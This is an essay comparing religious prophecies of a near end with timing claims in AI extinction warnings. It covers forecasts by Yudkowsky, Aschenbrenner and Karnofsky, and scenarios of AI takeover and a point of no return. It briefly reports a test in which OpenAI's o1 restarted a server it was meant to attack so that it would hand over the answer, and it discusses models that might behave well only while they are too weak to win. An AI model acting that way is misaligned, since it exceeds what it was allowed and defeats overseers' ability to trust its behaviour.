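# Imminence and Urgency Claims in AI Extinction Warnings

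## What it means to say that the end is near

An imminence claim is a statement that a decisive event is near, with or without a date. Religious movements have made such claims for thousands of years, usually about a divine judgment, and similar claims are now common in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and writers warn that machines much more capable than people could pursue unintended goals, that people could lose the power to correct them, and that human extinction could follow. Many of them add that the danger is a few years off, that this century is the most important in history, or that what people do this decade will settle the outcome.

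Critics have noticed that AI extinction warnings resemble prophecy. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, finds the same six stages in religious stories of the end and in AI extinction scenarios, from a corrupt present through prophecy and tribulation to a utopia. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The resemblance alone does not support that inference, because whether a warning is sound depends on the reasons for it. Floods are a real danger even though people have told flood stories for millennia. The comparison is still useful because religious communities have spent two thousand years working out what "near" can mean, and they have left a record of what happens when the event does not come.

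### Soon, important, now

People who say the end is near tend to make three claims together. The first is that the event will come soon. The second is that the present period matters more than others, because the people alive in it have unusual influence over everything that comes after. The third is that people must act now, because starting later would be too late.

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in six months, and no rocket can reach it. The impact is imminent, but nothing anyone does in those months will affect it, so there is no reason to hurry.

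Now suppose the asteroid is large enough to end humanity and will arrive in three hundred years, and engineers can deflect it at any time in the next eighty years but not afterwards. This century would have more influence over the future than any other. Yet the impact is far off, and it may be wisest to wait twenty years for better rockets.

Or suppose the rock is smaller and will destroy one city two hundred years from now. The only chance to deflect it comes next spring, and a later century will have to deal with a much bigger rock. People must act now, although the impact is distant and this is not the most important century.

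The claim that a danger is coming soon implies that people must act now only if they can still change the outcome and the work will take about as long as the time they have left. If the work must be finished within *T* years and takes *L* years, people can wait *T* − *L* years before starting. A danger thirty years off that needs thirty years of preparation is therefore urgent today, while people could wait four years to start on a danger five years off that needs one year of preparation.

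The last chance to act may also come well before the catastrophe. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who want to reduce the risk should care about the point of no return, the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three ways that day could come before AI takes over. A dangerous system may still be isolated in its developer's laboratory while rivals are about to build their own, with no time left to dissuade them. Weaker systems may earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Or persuasive AI may have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends attending to "the time of action" rather than the time of the event.

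Kokotajlo allows that influence might decline over several years instead of vanishing in a day. That possibility deserves more weight than he gives it. If the loss is gradual, no single year is the last chance to act, but some influence is lost with each year of delay.

### Timelines, medians and modes

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters express it as a probability distribution, which gives the chance that AI will reach that level by each year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. The mode is the most likely year.

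The most likely year and the median can be far apart. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance of under three years and a 50% chance of under ten, so the median is ten years. But the first three years carry about 8% each on average, and the next seven under 4% each. Unless the distribution is unusually uneven, the most likely single year is one of the first three. People told this will probably plan differently from people told there is an even chance it will take under ten years, although both descriptions fit the same forecast.

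A timeline also needs a clearly stated event. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as able as human experts at nearly all intellectual work, though Thelot notes that people dispute the definition. Superintelligence usually means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all such work, but Thelot, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reserves the term for an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. Forecasters who use different definitions can give different dates even if they expect the same progress in AI.

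None of these events is extinction, although news reports often blur the difference. When Kokotajlo moved one of his forecasts later, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The forecast was about when AI systems would write software autonomously and so speed up their own development. *AI 2027*, the scenario of runaway AI development that he published in April 2025, is open to a similar confusion. A scenario follows one plausible path in detail, and the year in its title need not be its author's median forecast. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded that September, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029.

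### Nearness in the New Testament

Christian thinking about the nearness of the end goes back largely to a speech that Jesus gives shortly before his arrest. After he says that the Jerusalem temple will fall, four disciples ask him when this will happen and what sign will show it. His answer fills *Chapter 13* of Mark in the annotated Bible of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB). He says that wars, earthquakes and famines will come first, but they are only the start of the labor pains. Later the sun will darken and the Son of Man will come in the clouds. Just as new leaves on a fig tree show that summer is near, these events will show that he is "at the gates". In Mark 13:30, Jesus says that "this generation will not pass away until all these things have taken place." But two verses later he says that only the Father knows the day or the hour, not the angels or the Son.

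A dated prediction is an imminence claim that names a day, a year or a short period, so it can be proved wrong once that time has passed. Mark 13:30, on its plainest reading, is a dated prediction with a wide margin, because its deadline is the end of a generation, which has no exact length. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Mark 13:30*, written for Bible translators, takes the obvious meaning of "generation" to be the people alive at the same time as Jesus. InterVarsity Press' *Mark 13:30* explains that the verse troubles believers because, if it refers to the second coming, Jesus was mistaken, which many Christians cannot accept.

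Some interpreters have therefore taken "this generation" to mean the Jewish people throughout their history, or the whole human race. In their notes to *Matthew, Chapter 24*, where the same saying appears, the USCCB's editors reject both readings and suggest that Matthew may have meant his own community's generation. Others limit the period to one generation but reinterpret the event. Ligonier's *Within a Generation* (2016) reads the darkened sun as figurative language for the fall of a power within history, and denies that the verse concerns the coming at the end of the world. On that reading, the prediction could have been fulfilled when the Romans destroyed the temple in AD 70, about forty years after the speech.

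Matthew follows the saying about the generation with one about ignorance. "But of that day and hour no one knows," Jesus says in Matthew 24:36, and the comparisons that come next illustrate this. People ate, drank and married until the day Noah entered the ark. A householder who knew the hour of a burglary would stay awake for it, but since he does not know, he has to be ready every night. The wicked servant in the closing parable tells himself that his master is long delayed. Matthew can therefore urge people to act now without claiming that the end will come soon. An unknown date is reason enough, provided that the event is certain and leaves no time to prepare once it begins. The bishops' editors add that watching, for Matthew, means doing one's ordinary duties faithfully rather than dropping them to wait.

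The servants, however, cannot stop the master from returning, and their readiness affects only how they fare when he does. Most AI warnings concern an event that people might prevent, so the urgent task is to try to prevent it, not just to prepare for it. An article in The Conversation on the history of the word "apocalypse" similarly contrasts the end that some believers welcome because it brings salvation with a secular apocalypse, which is something to avoid.

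By the time of the second letter of Peter, the first Christians had died, and the delay in Christ's return needed an explanation. In *2 Peter, Chapter 3*, in the USCCB's edition, scoffers ask, "Where is the promise of his coming?" and say that everything has stayed the same since the creation. The letter replies that the world has already perished once, in the flood, so past stability guarantees nothing; that "with the Lord one day is like a thousand years" (3:8); and that the Lord is delaying out of patience, to give people time to repent.

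The appeal to the flood is a proper answer to the scoffers' reasoning, whatever one thinks of the flood itself, because it offers a counterexample to the rule that nothing ever changes. The reply that a day may be a thousand years is much weaker, because "soon" then no longer rules out any date.

### Near, but at no known time

The remaining claim is undated imminence, which holds that the end is near but that its time cannot be known. Two bishops argued over it between 418 and 420. Augustine of Hippo told Hesychius, in a letter that Roman Letters gives in translation, that calculating the time is "nothing other than wanting to know what he said no one can know." Hesychius agreed in *Letter 198* that nobody can compute the day, but held that Christians should read the signs. He thought most of the signs had already appeared, including the solar eclipse of July 19, 418 and the barbarian attacks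 of his own time.

In his longer reply, which Foldy analyzes in a thesis on the correspondence, Augustine considered interpreters' attempts to calculate the length of "the last hour", the phrase the first letter of John uses for its own time. If the relevant day lasts six thousand years and has twenty-four hours, he reasoned, one hour is 250 years. John wrote around AD 100, so his last hour had ended some seventy years before Augustine took up the question. Augustine accepted that he was living in the last times, but thought they might last one more day or another thousand years.

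He also had a pastoral reason. People who believed in a particular time and then saw it pass would conclude that the other promises of the faith were false too. Apollinarius of Laodicea had already predicted that the end would come in 490. He read the seventy weeks in the Book of Daniel as weeks of years and counted the resulting 490 years (70 × 7) from the birth of Christ. Jerome, the Bible translator, remarked that if nothing happened that year, later generations would have to revise the interpretation.

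The Seventh-day Adventist Church teaches as formal doctrine that the end is near, but it sets no date. The church grew out of the Millerites, an American movement whose own predicted date for Christ's return passed in the 1840s. Under the church's Belief 25, fulfilled prophecy and the condition of the world show that Christ's coming is near, but "the time of that event has not been revealed", so members should always be ready. The church adds that anyone who claims to know the date is either mistaken or trying to manipulate people. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) compares Adventists with followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who had announced the Rapture for May 21, 2011, because the two groups had similar theology but only Camping's followers had a date.

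The Adventist text used "imminent" until 2015, when delegates replaced it with "near". According to an Adventist commentary, *Fundamental Belief Number 25 (The Second Coming of Christ)*, they made the change because "near" is biblical and "imminent" is not. The change was not a retreat from the earlier claim. *Delegates Approve Landmark Update of Fundamental Beliefs* (McChesney, 2015) reports that the church's president told delegates the revisions altered no belief. *How the Adventist Church Changed its Fundamental Beliefs in San Antonio*, a critical account of the meeting by Geraty, a delegate, counts Belief 25 among the simple changes.

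Adventist doctrine set no date for Jesus's return. According to the commentary, most Adventists used to expect it within five or ten years, and certainly within their lifetimes, but such urgency is hard to maintain over several generations. Other Christians seem to distinguish more between believing that the end is near and expecting to live to see it. In a Pew Research Center survey of December 2022, which The Conversation cites, 39% of the Americans polled believed that they were living in the end times, but only 10% said that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetimes.

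An undated claim that the end is near can last because it assigns no probability to any particular year, so years in which nothing happens do not count against it. A dated prediction fails if its date passes and nothing has happened. Its followers may choose a new date, but that is a new prediction. Believers in an undated claim can also keep finding signs, since every century has wars and eclipses.

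If believers put a number on "near", the passing years could count as evidence against their claim. If they gave the end a 10% chance each year, the probability of twenty years passing without it would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the probability of fifty would be about half of one percent. After fifty such years, a fair-minded believer would have to give up the 10%. Leaving the number out shields the claim from this evidence, but it also makes the claim useless to someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project.

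An AI timeline with honest probabilities falls between the two. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years, ten years without AGI would not refute her, but it would count against her. A rival who had given AGI only a 5% chance in the same decade would have put 95% on that outcome, so the evidence would favor the rival by 95 to 50, or nearly two to one. A series of such forecasts can build up a track record, as long as the forecaster leaves the old numbers and definitions unchanged. If she pushes her median date a year later every year without new evidence, she is making an undated claim of imminence, even though it includes numbers.

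## What the AI warnings say about time

A warning about AI can give a time for reaching a level of ability, for the point of no return, or for extinction itself. Six well-known texts from 2017 to 2026 differ widely in their claims about timing. The writers who are surest that superintelligence would kill everyone decline to say when it will arrive. The writer who gives the most dates is predicting what machines will be able to do, and he thinks people can manage the dangers.

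### Warnings without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out his view of timing in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students answer a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

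He argues that nothing will play this role for AGI, because people will be able to explain away every sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers learned partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Researchers also cannot rely on their own sense of how hard the work is, because their job is always to do what current tools can barely manage. He firmly predicts only that no unmistakable sign, accepted by everyone, will appear ten, five or two years before AGI.

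Yudkowsky is much less committal about the date of AGI itself. He thinks people can rarely predict the timing of a major invention with confidence more than a year or two ahead, and he doesn't claim to be able to do better. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. These hand-picked cases cannot show how often distant forecasts turn out wrong, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was about right. He argues that forecasters are in the same state of mind in both cases, because they do not yet see how to build the invention.

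Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no program would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores were then between 50% and 60%. Within months, researchers had a system that reached about 70%, which was still below 80% but close enough that the prediction no longer looked safe.

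None of this shows that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that it does. He argues that work should start at once even if AGI is not imminent, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that if people knew aliens would land in thirty years, they would begin preparing today.

By March 2023 Yudkowsky's tone had changed. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In an article for TIME, he called instead for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He wrote that if somebody builds "a too-powerful AI, under present conditions", he expects every human being and all other biological life to die "shortly thereafter". The only interval he gives is between the building of the AI and the deaths. On dates, he writes that "we definitely can't calculate in advance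 what happens when."

He does estimate how long the safety work will take. AI research took more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the abilities of 2023, and he thinks making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half as long. On that estimate, work begun in 2023 would be too late for any superhuman AI that arrived before the 2050s. The article therefore treats the work as urgent because it would take so long, and that reasoning would hold even if superhuman AI were still fairly far off.

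Readers could still conclude that Yudkowsky had set a deadline. He quotes an email from his partner about a girl called Nina who had lost a tooth, and writes of the grief of thinking that a daughter will not get a chance to grow up. Children start losing teeth at about six, so the passage suggests a catastrophe before the mid-2030s, although he is describing a fear rather than making a forecast. He also becomes more certain as he goes on. Near the beginning, he calls the death of everyone the most likely result of building such a machine; by the end, he writes that "everyone will die" if people go ahead. In a note added on March 31, he dropped the condition too, writing "I expect that we all die" because he did not think governments would do what he asked.

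Two years later, in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2025), distinguished more carefully between whether AI will cause extinction and when. They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Predicting the winning lottery numbers is a hard call, for example, but predicting that a particular ticket will lose is an easy one. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, counts this passage among the best in the book.

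They consider it easy to predict that someone will probably eventually build any technology the laws of physics allow, and that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. They consider the date hard to predict. They write that "we don't know when the world ends" if countries change nothing about how they handle AI, "nor even whether we have ten years left." *Book Review*, a long and sympathetic summary that quotes these passages, accepts the main claim only with "probably" added before "dies".

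The lottery comparison makes the second prediction, about how superintelligence would turn out, look easier than it is. People can predict that a ticket will lose because they can count the tickets, but nobody has a comparable count of superintelligences and their outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for their odds, so confidence in the prediction should depend on the quality of their argument.

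*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, says that a breakthrough might take another ten years or come tomorrow, and that "nobody knows right now." It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. The page adds, correctly, that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off.

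But nearly all their examples came sooner than people expected. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimate for the first truly general AI from 2049 to 2033 in two years. The New York Times suggested in 1903 that a working flying machine might take a million years or more, about two months before the Wrights flew. Wilbur Wright's discouraged forecast is given as fifty years in the 2017 essay but as a thousand on the website. The examples don't include fusion power, which people have expected within a few decades since the 1950s. Someone who reads that nobody knows the date, and then reads example after example of early arrivals, will probably conclude that the date is near.

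### Aschenbrenner's calendar

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence would exist by the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner derives his most famous date, AGI by 2027, in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measures growth in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. The computing power that developers used to train leading models was growing by about half a step a year. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, added roughly another half. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, the total came to between four and a half and six steps, and he likens the improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. He expects three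 to six more steps by the end of 2027, with five as his best guess. He adds the gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which includes giving models tools and letting them work on a problem for longer. He argues that another jump as large as the last one could well produce a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is how he defines AGI.

Aschenbrenner's best guess of five steps is on the generous side. He expects about two from algorithms, so three must come from hardware, and he calls two from hardware very likely but three only plausible. A bigger weakness is his inference from computing power to ability. Nobody has a scale on which a preschooler, a high-schooler and an AI researcher are equally spaced, and he calls such comparisons flawed himself. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of imminence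 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's confidence varies within *Situational Awareness*. He starts the first chapter by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible." Near the end of the chapter he writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027," but in the next paragraph he says "the error bars are large." He also admits a very real chance that progress will stall because developers run out of text to train on. In his last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he writes, "Before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence," and later calls his story the single most likely scenario. The second claim is weaker, because the most likely of many scenarios can have a probability well below one half.

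Aschenbrenner gives no date for extinction. He takes seriously the possibility that people will destroy one another with the new technology or fail to control it, but he considers these risks manageable and thinks the people he calls "doomers" have lost touch with how AI works in practice. He does give a rough time for something like a point of no return, writing that the fate of the world rests on perhaps a few hundred people for "the next few years" and that someday it will be out of their hands.

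### Statements for many signatures

The two remaining texts are short, and their drafters needed wording that people with different timelines could sign. The Center for AI Safety published the first, a single sentence, with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They give no date or probability and do not say that the danger is near.

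The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests why the warning doesn't need a date. Governments prepare for both without knowing when they will happen, because either could happen in any year. In the same press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that it was "not too early" to put safeguards in place, which does not suggest that this was the last chance to do so.

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky expected that even when AGI was nearly complete, prestigious heads of AI research groups would still be publishing articles on the folly of worrying about the destruction of all life. The list of signatories counts against this detail, since Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement, though no leader from Meta did. Their signatures don't contradict his firm forecast, because people can agree that a risk is serious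 without agreeing that it is near.

The second statement came from employees of the AI companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by July 29, 2026, more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Their letter, reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on the blog thezvi, says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." The signatories see "a real risk" that progress will then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They ask for an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace AI development, in case society needs to buy time. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they never mention extinction.

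The event that might be near is a capability, automated AI research, and the drafters hedged the claim three times by writing that the companies *believe* that they *could be* *close*. The sentence would be true even if that capability were thirty years away, as long as the companies sincerely believed it could be close. Soares, who went through the letter clause by clause, noticed "weasel-words" in this part but still called it solid. He was harsher about the opening, where the signatories say only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", even though by his account experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilization range from 2% to more than 90%.

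Some signatories were more specific in individual statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, "plausible within the next two years". His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Both reasons support the same request, because international agreements and methods of checking them take years to develop.

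The letter is the closest thing so far to the alarm that Yudkowsky said would never sound, because more than a thousand insiders used it to voice their worry together. It falls short because even its signers disagree about how much time is left.

### The warnings beside the prophecies

The table compares the six texts with three prophecies, one that names a day, one that names a generation and one that leaves the hour unknown.

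| Text | Event | Time given | How certain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* | AGI | None | Sure that no agreed sign will come first; agnostic about the date | General agreement, before AGI exists, that it is near |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | Extinction, if someone builds a too-powerful AI | None, except "shortly thereafter" | From "most likely" to "will" | Such an AI exists and people survive |
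| Center for AI Safety | Extinction, as a risk | None | No probability | Evidence that the risk is negligible |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI, then superintelligence | 2027, then the end of the decade | From "strikingly plausible" to "will" | The years pass without them |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence | None; perhaps under ten years | Nearly certain of the outcome; agnostic about the date | Superintelligence exists, by present methods, and people survive |
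| July 2026 letter | Automated AI research, then loss of control | "Close", with hedges | "A real risk" | Automated research brings no dangerous acceleration |
| Camping's prophecy | The Rapture | May 21, 2011 | Certain | The day passes |
| Mark 13:30 | The coming of the Son of Man | "This generation" | Certain | The generation dies |
| Matthew 24:36 | The same | Unknown day and hour | Certain | No date can |

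Aschenbrenner's forecasts come closest to fixed-day predictions, though the resemblance is loose. In his more careful sentences he called AGI by 2027 only plausible, so reaching 2028 without AGI would count against him without refuting him. He stated his forecast about superintelligence flatly, which makes it a dated prediction with a margin of a few years. Unlike Camping, he reasoned from how fast computing power and algorithms improve, and anyone can check those rates before his deadline. By contrast, a Christian living in 450 could measure nothing that would show whether Apollinarius's count of 490 years from the birth of Christ was on track.

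Among the AI warnings, Yudkowsky's story of Nina's tooth is closest to Jesus's phrase "this generation." Both describe the time left in terms of the lifetimes of people now living, and make listeners feel that the end concerns their own families. But Jesus states the limit as a promise, while Yudkowsky reports what a frightened parent thinks.

The undated AI warnings share more with the unknown hour than the lack of a date. Yudkowsky describes some of MIRI's early supporters as counting on a delay, much as the wicked servant did. He says people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate next year when a year had passed, and he calls saying "later" addictive. On signs, he is closer to Augustine than to Hesychius, since he denies that anyone can tell from events how much time remains.

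The comparison with Matthew fails because the Father already knows the hour, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares warn of something that happens only if people build a particular machine, so there is no settled date for anyone to know. The Book of Jonah is a closer parallel than any of the three prophecies in the table. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city. A warning that prevents disaster in this way will look false afterwards because the predicted disaster never happened.

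### Could anything refute an undated warning?

A skeptic may object that nothing could ever count against a warning with no date. Every year without a catastrophe is consistent with the warning, and if the catastrophe comes, nobody will be left to confirm it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers thought experiments in support of an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence.

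The objection is overstated, because building a superintelligence with present methods would refute the book's main claim if everyone survived. No one should want to run that test, since it would be fatal if the claim is true. Years without a catastrophe before then don't count against the claim, just as ten years without a hundred-ton truck don't refute an engineer's warning that a bridge would collapse under one.

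Defenders of the warning can add that it rests on claims about AI systems that researchers can examine now. According to passages from the book quoted in *Book Review*, training a system to succeed also makes it behave as if it wants to succeed. The review gives an example from a hacking test, in which OpenAI's o1 model found that the server it was supposed to attack was not running and worked out how to start the server so that it would hand over the answer. The book also claims that the preferences a system ends up with are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, and that nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers well enough to find out what it is aiming at. The case for the warning could weaken if models kept to their intended aims in situations quite unlike their training, or if researchers learned to read those aims directly.

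This reply is correct but limited, because all the evidence comes from systems weaker than the one in the warning. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If models pass every such test for the next five years, Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer that a system too weak to win has good reason to behave. If those results were 90% likely on their view and 95% likely on a skeptic's, the results would favor the skeptic by only 95 to 90. To make the warning testable before superintelligence exists, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say which results their view makes unlikely.

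Vague conditions make the warnings even harder to refute. In TIME, Yudkowsky never says how powerful "too-powerful" is, and he writes that the key thresholds may not be obvious. Whatever system people survive, he can answer that it was not powerful enough. The book is clearer, defining superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. Kraus (2025) gives his verdict in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. If he is right, evidence could still settle those questions, which helps defend the book against the charge that its claims cannot be refuted, but it is then hard to see how the outcome could be an easy call.

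The charge applies best to Yudkowsky's remark that he expects everyone to die. The remark gives no condition or date, so only lasting survival could show that he was wrong. He could have made it easier to test by stating a rate. One reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and stays at twenty until the 1 appears, so someone who says "about twenty more" after every roll is not necessarily cheating. But a long enough run without a 1 would count against her claim that the die has twenty sides.

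Yudkowsky's question to the panel would work just as well on people who share his view. They could name the most capable system they are confident will leave everyone alive, and the finding about such systems that would most reduce their fear. Their answers could turn out to be wrong within a few years, even if the warning itself never includes a date.

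## Whether this is the most important century

A warning can leave out the date and still claim that people alive now have more influence over the future than anyone before or after them. The philosopher Derek Parfit made that claim long before the current AI warnings. He wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in 2011, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought science was giving people unprecedented power to change the world and themselves, and that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

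In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill notes that Parfit hardly argued for this claim, and describes two views that could support it. The first is that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which extinction risk is high now but will become very low if people survive the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the phrase, imagining that some civilizations on other planets learn to control their technology while others perish. The second view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that people will soon invent something, probably superintelligence, that lets whoever controls it fix their values in place forever.

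### Karnofsky's case for this century

Parfit spoke of several centuries, but Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for this one in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes. He gives the phrase two meanings. The weaker is that this century is the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else, such as AI systems or digital copies of people. The stronger is that whatever takes over will also build stable civilizations across the galaxy, so this century will shape billions of years.

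Karnofsky starts from economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy doubles about every 35 years. He calculates in *This Can't Go On* that after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up until it hits a physical limit, or end in collapse. Some readers replied that creativity could keep improving life without using more material, but Karnofsky disputes this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*.

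If he is right, this is one of about eighty centuries in which growth can be this fast. That makes it unusual, but if nothing else distinguished it from the others, its chance of being the most important would be just over 1%.

Karnofsky singles out this century because of AI. If AI could do all the human work behind scientific and technological progress, its owners could run vast numbers of copies and speed up invention enormously. The economy might then double every year, a pace it could sustain for at most about 250 years before reaching the limit set by the number of atoms. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Five years later, the employees' letter reported that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, one part of the work he had in mind.

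Karnofsky next argues that a civilization with such advanced technology could expand into space by sending spacecraft to other stars, mining their planets and building lasting settlements. Nobody else seems to have done this in our galaxy. Even someone who thinks it will take another 100,000 years must accept that people today live very near the start of this expansion, because the delay would be too small to see on a timeline of the whole galaxy. But 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries, and Karnofsky has to show that this one is the most important. He grants that the slower view is less urgent for people alive now.

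The last step is lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky explains that no past ruler could freeze a society forever because rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, nobody could watch everyone, and natural events disrupted plans. Digital people would not have to age, and whoever controlled the computers they lived on could monitor everything, keep backup copies and reset the environment whenever something important changed. An open society could choose lock-in at any time but could not reverse that choice later.

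Karnofsky calls this step weak in his title. A critic on the blog Overcoming Bias had objected that societies would still compete and that better technology would not obviously stop them from attacking one another. Karnofsky answers that the first developer might gain a lead of several centuries within months, that rival powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or that settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. These answers describe how lock-in could happen but don't give reasons to expect it. Without lock-in, this could still be the "most important century" in the weaker sense, but it would not settle what happens for billions of years.

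Karnofsky gives a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate research will arrive by 2100. He gives at least a 50% chance that such AI would soon lead to a world that humans no longer run and, if it does, at least a 50% chance that whatever runs the world could build a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying these estimates gives at least a one in three chance of the first outcome and at least a one in six chance of both. That roughly matches the 15% to 30% he gives for this being the most important century "in one sense or another".

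Karnofsky never says how to measure importance, which weakens this calculation. Without a measure, nobody can compare this century with, say, the one in which people first settle another galaxy.

### The objection from priors

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do if they spent a fixed amount of money or effort on direct work then instead of investing it. He asks how likely it is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live.

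He argues that, before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. A Scot who has no idea how funny she is should put her chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the same reasoning gives anyone alive today one chance in a million trillion of being among the million most influential, which is about as unlikely as dealing three royal flushes in a row.

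A smaller example shows how much evidence it would take to overcome such a starting probability, or prior. Suppose human history lasts 10,000 centuries, with each equally likely to be the most influential. The odds that ours is the most influential are then 1 to 9,999. Raising the probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would take evidence that is 9,999 ÷ 9, or about 1,100, times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

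Statisticians call that ratio a Bayes factor. According to MacAskill, a good clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. In the example, a factor of 3 would raise the probability from 0.01% to 0.03%, and a factor of 100 would raise it to about 1%. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about the future could provide stronger evidence than a clinical trial.

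He also finds the conclusion "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but only an order such as every suit in perfect sequence gives a player reason to doubt the shuffle, because an unshuffled pack would explain it much better. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most influential moment of all should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Present events are more vivid to them than distant ones, and anyone who wants the world to take extinction seriously has a motive to overestimate the danger.

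The comparison with clinical trials is a little misleading, because large Bayes factors are common in everyday life. A newspaper report of the winning lottery numbers overcomes odds of millions to one against those numbers, since newspapers rarely misprint them. MacAskill's doubt is still reasonable, because nobody has a comparably reliable source on how this century ranks among all those to come.

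MacAskill has another argument that does not depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last. She would have done more for the far future by passing her money on to us than by spending it herself. For the same reason, if knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries will be better placed than we are to help the far future.

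### Replies to the objection

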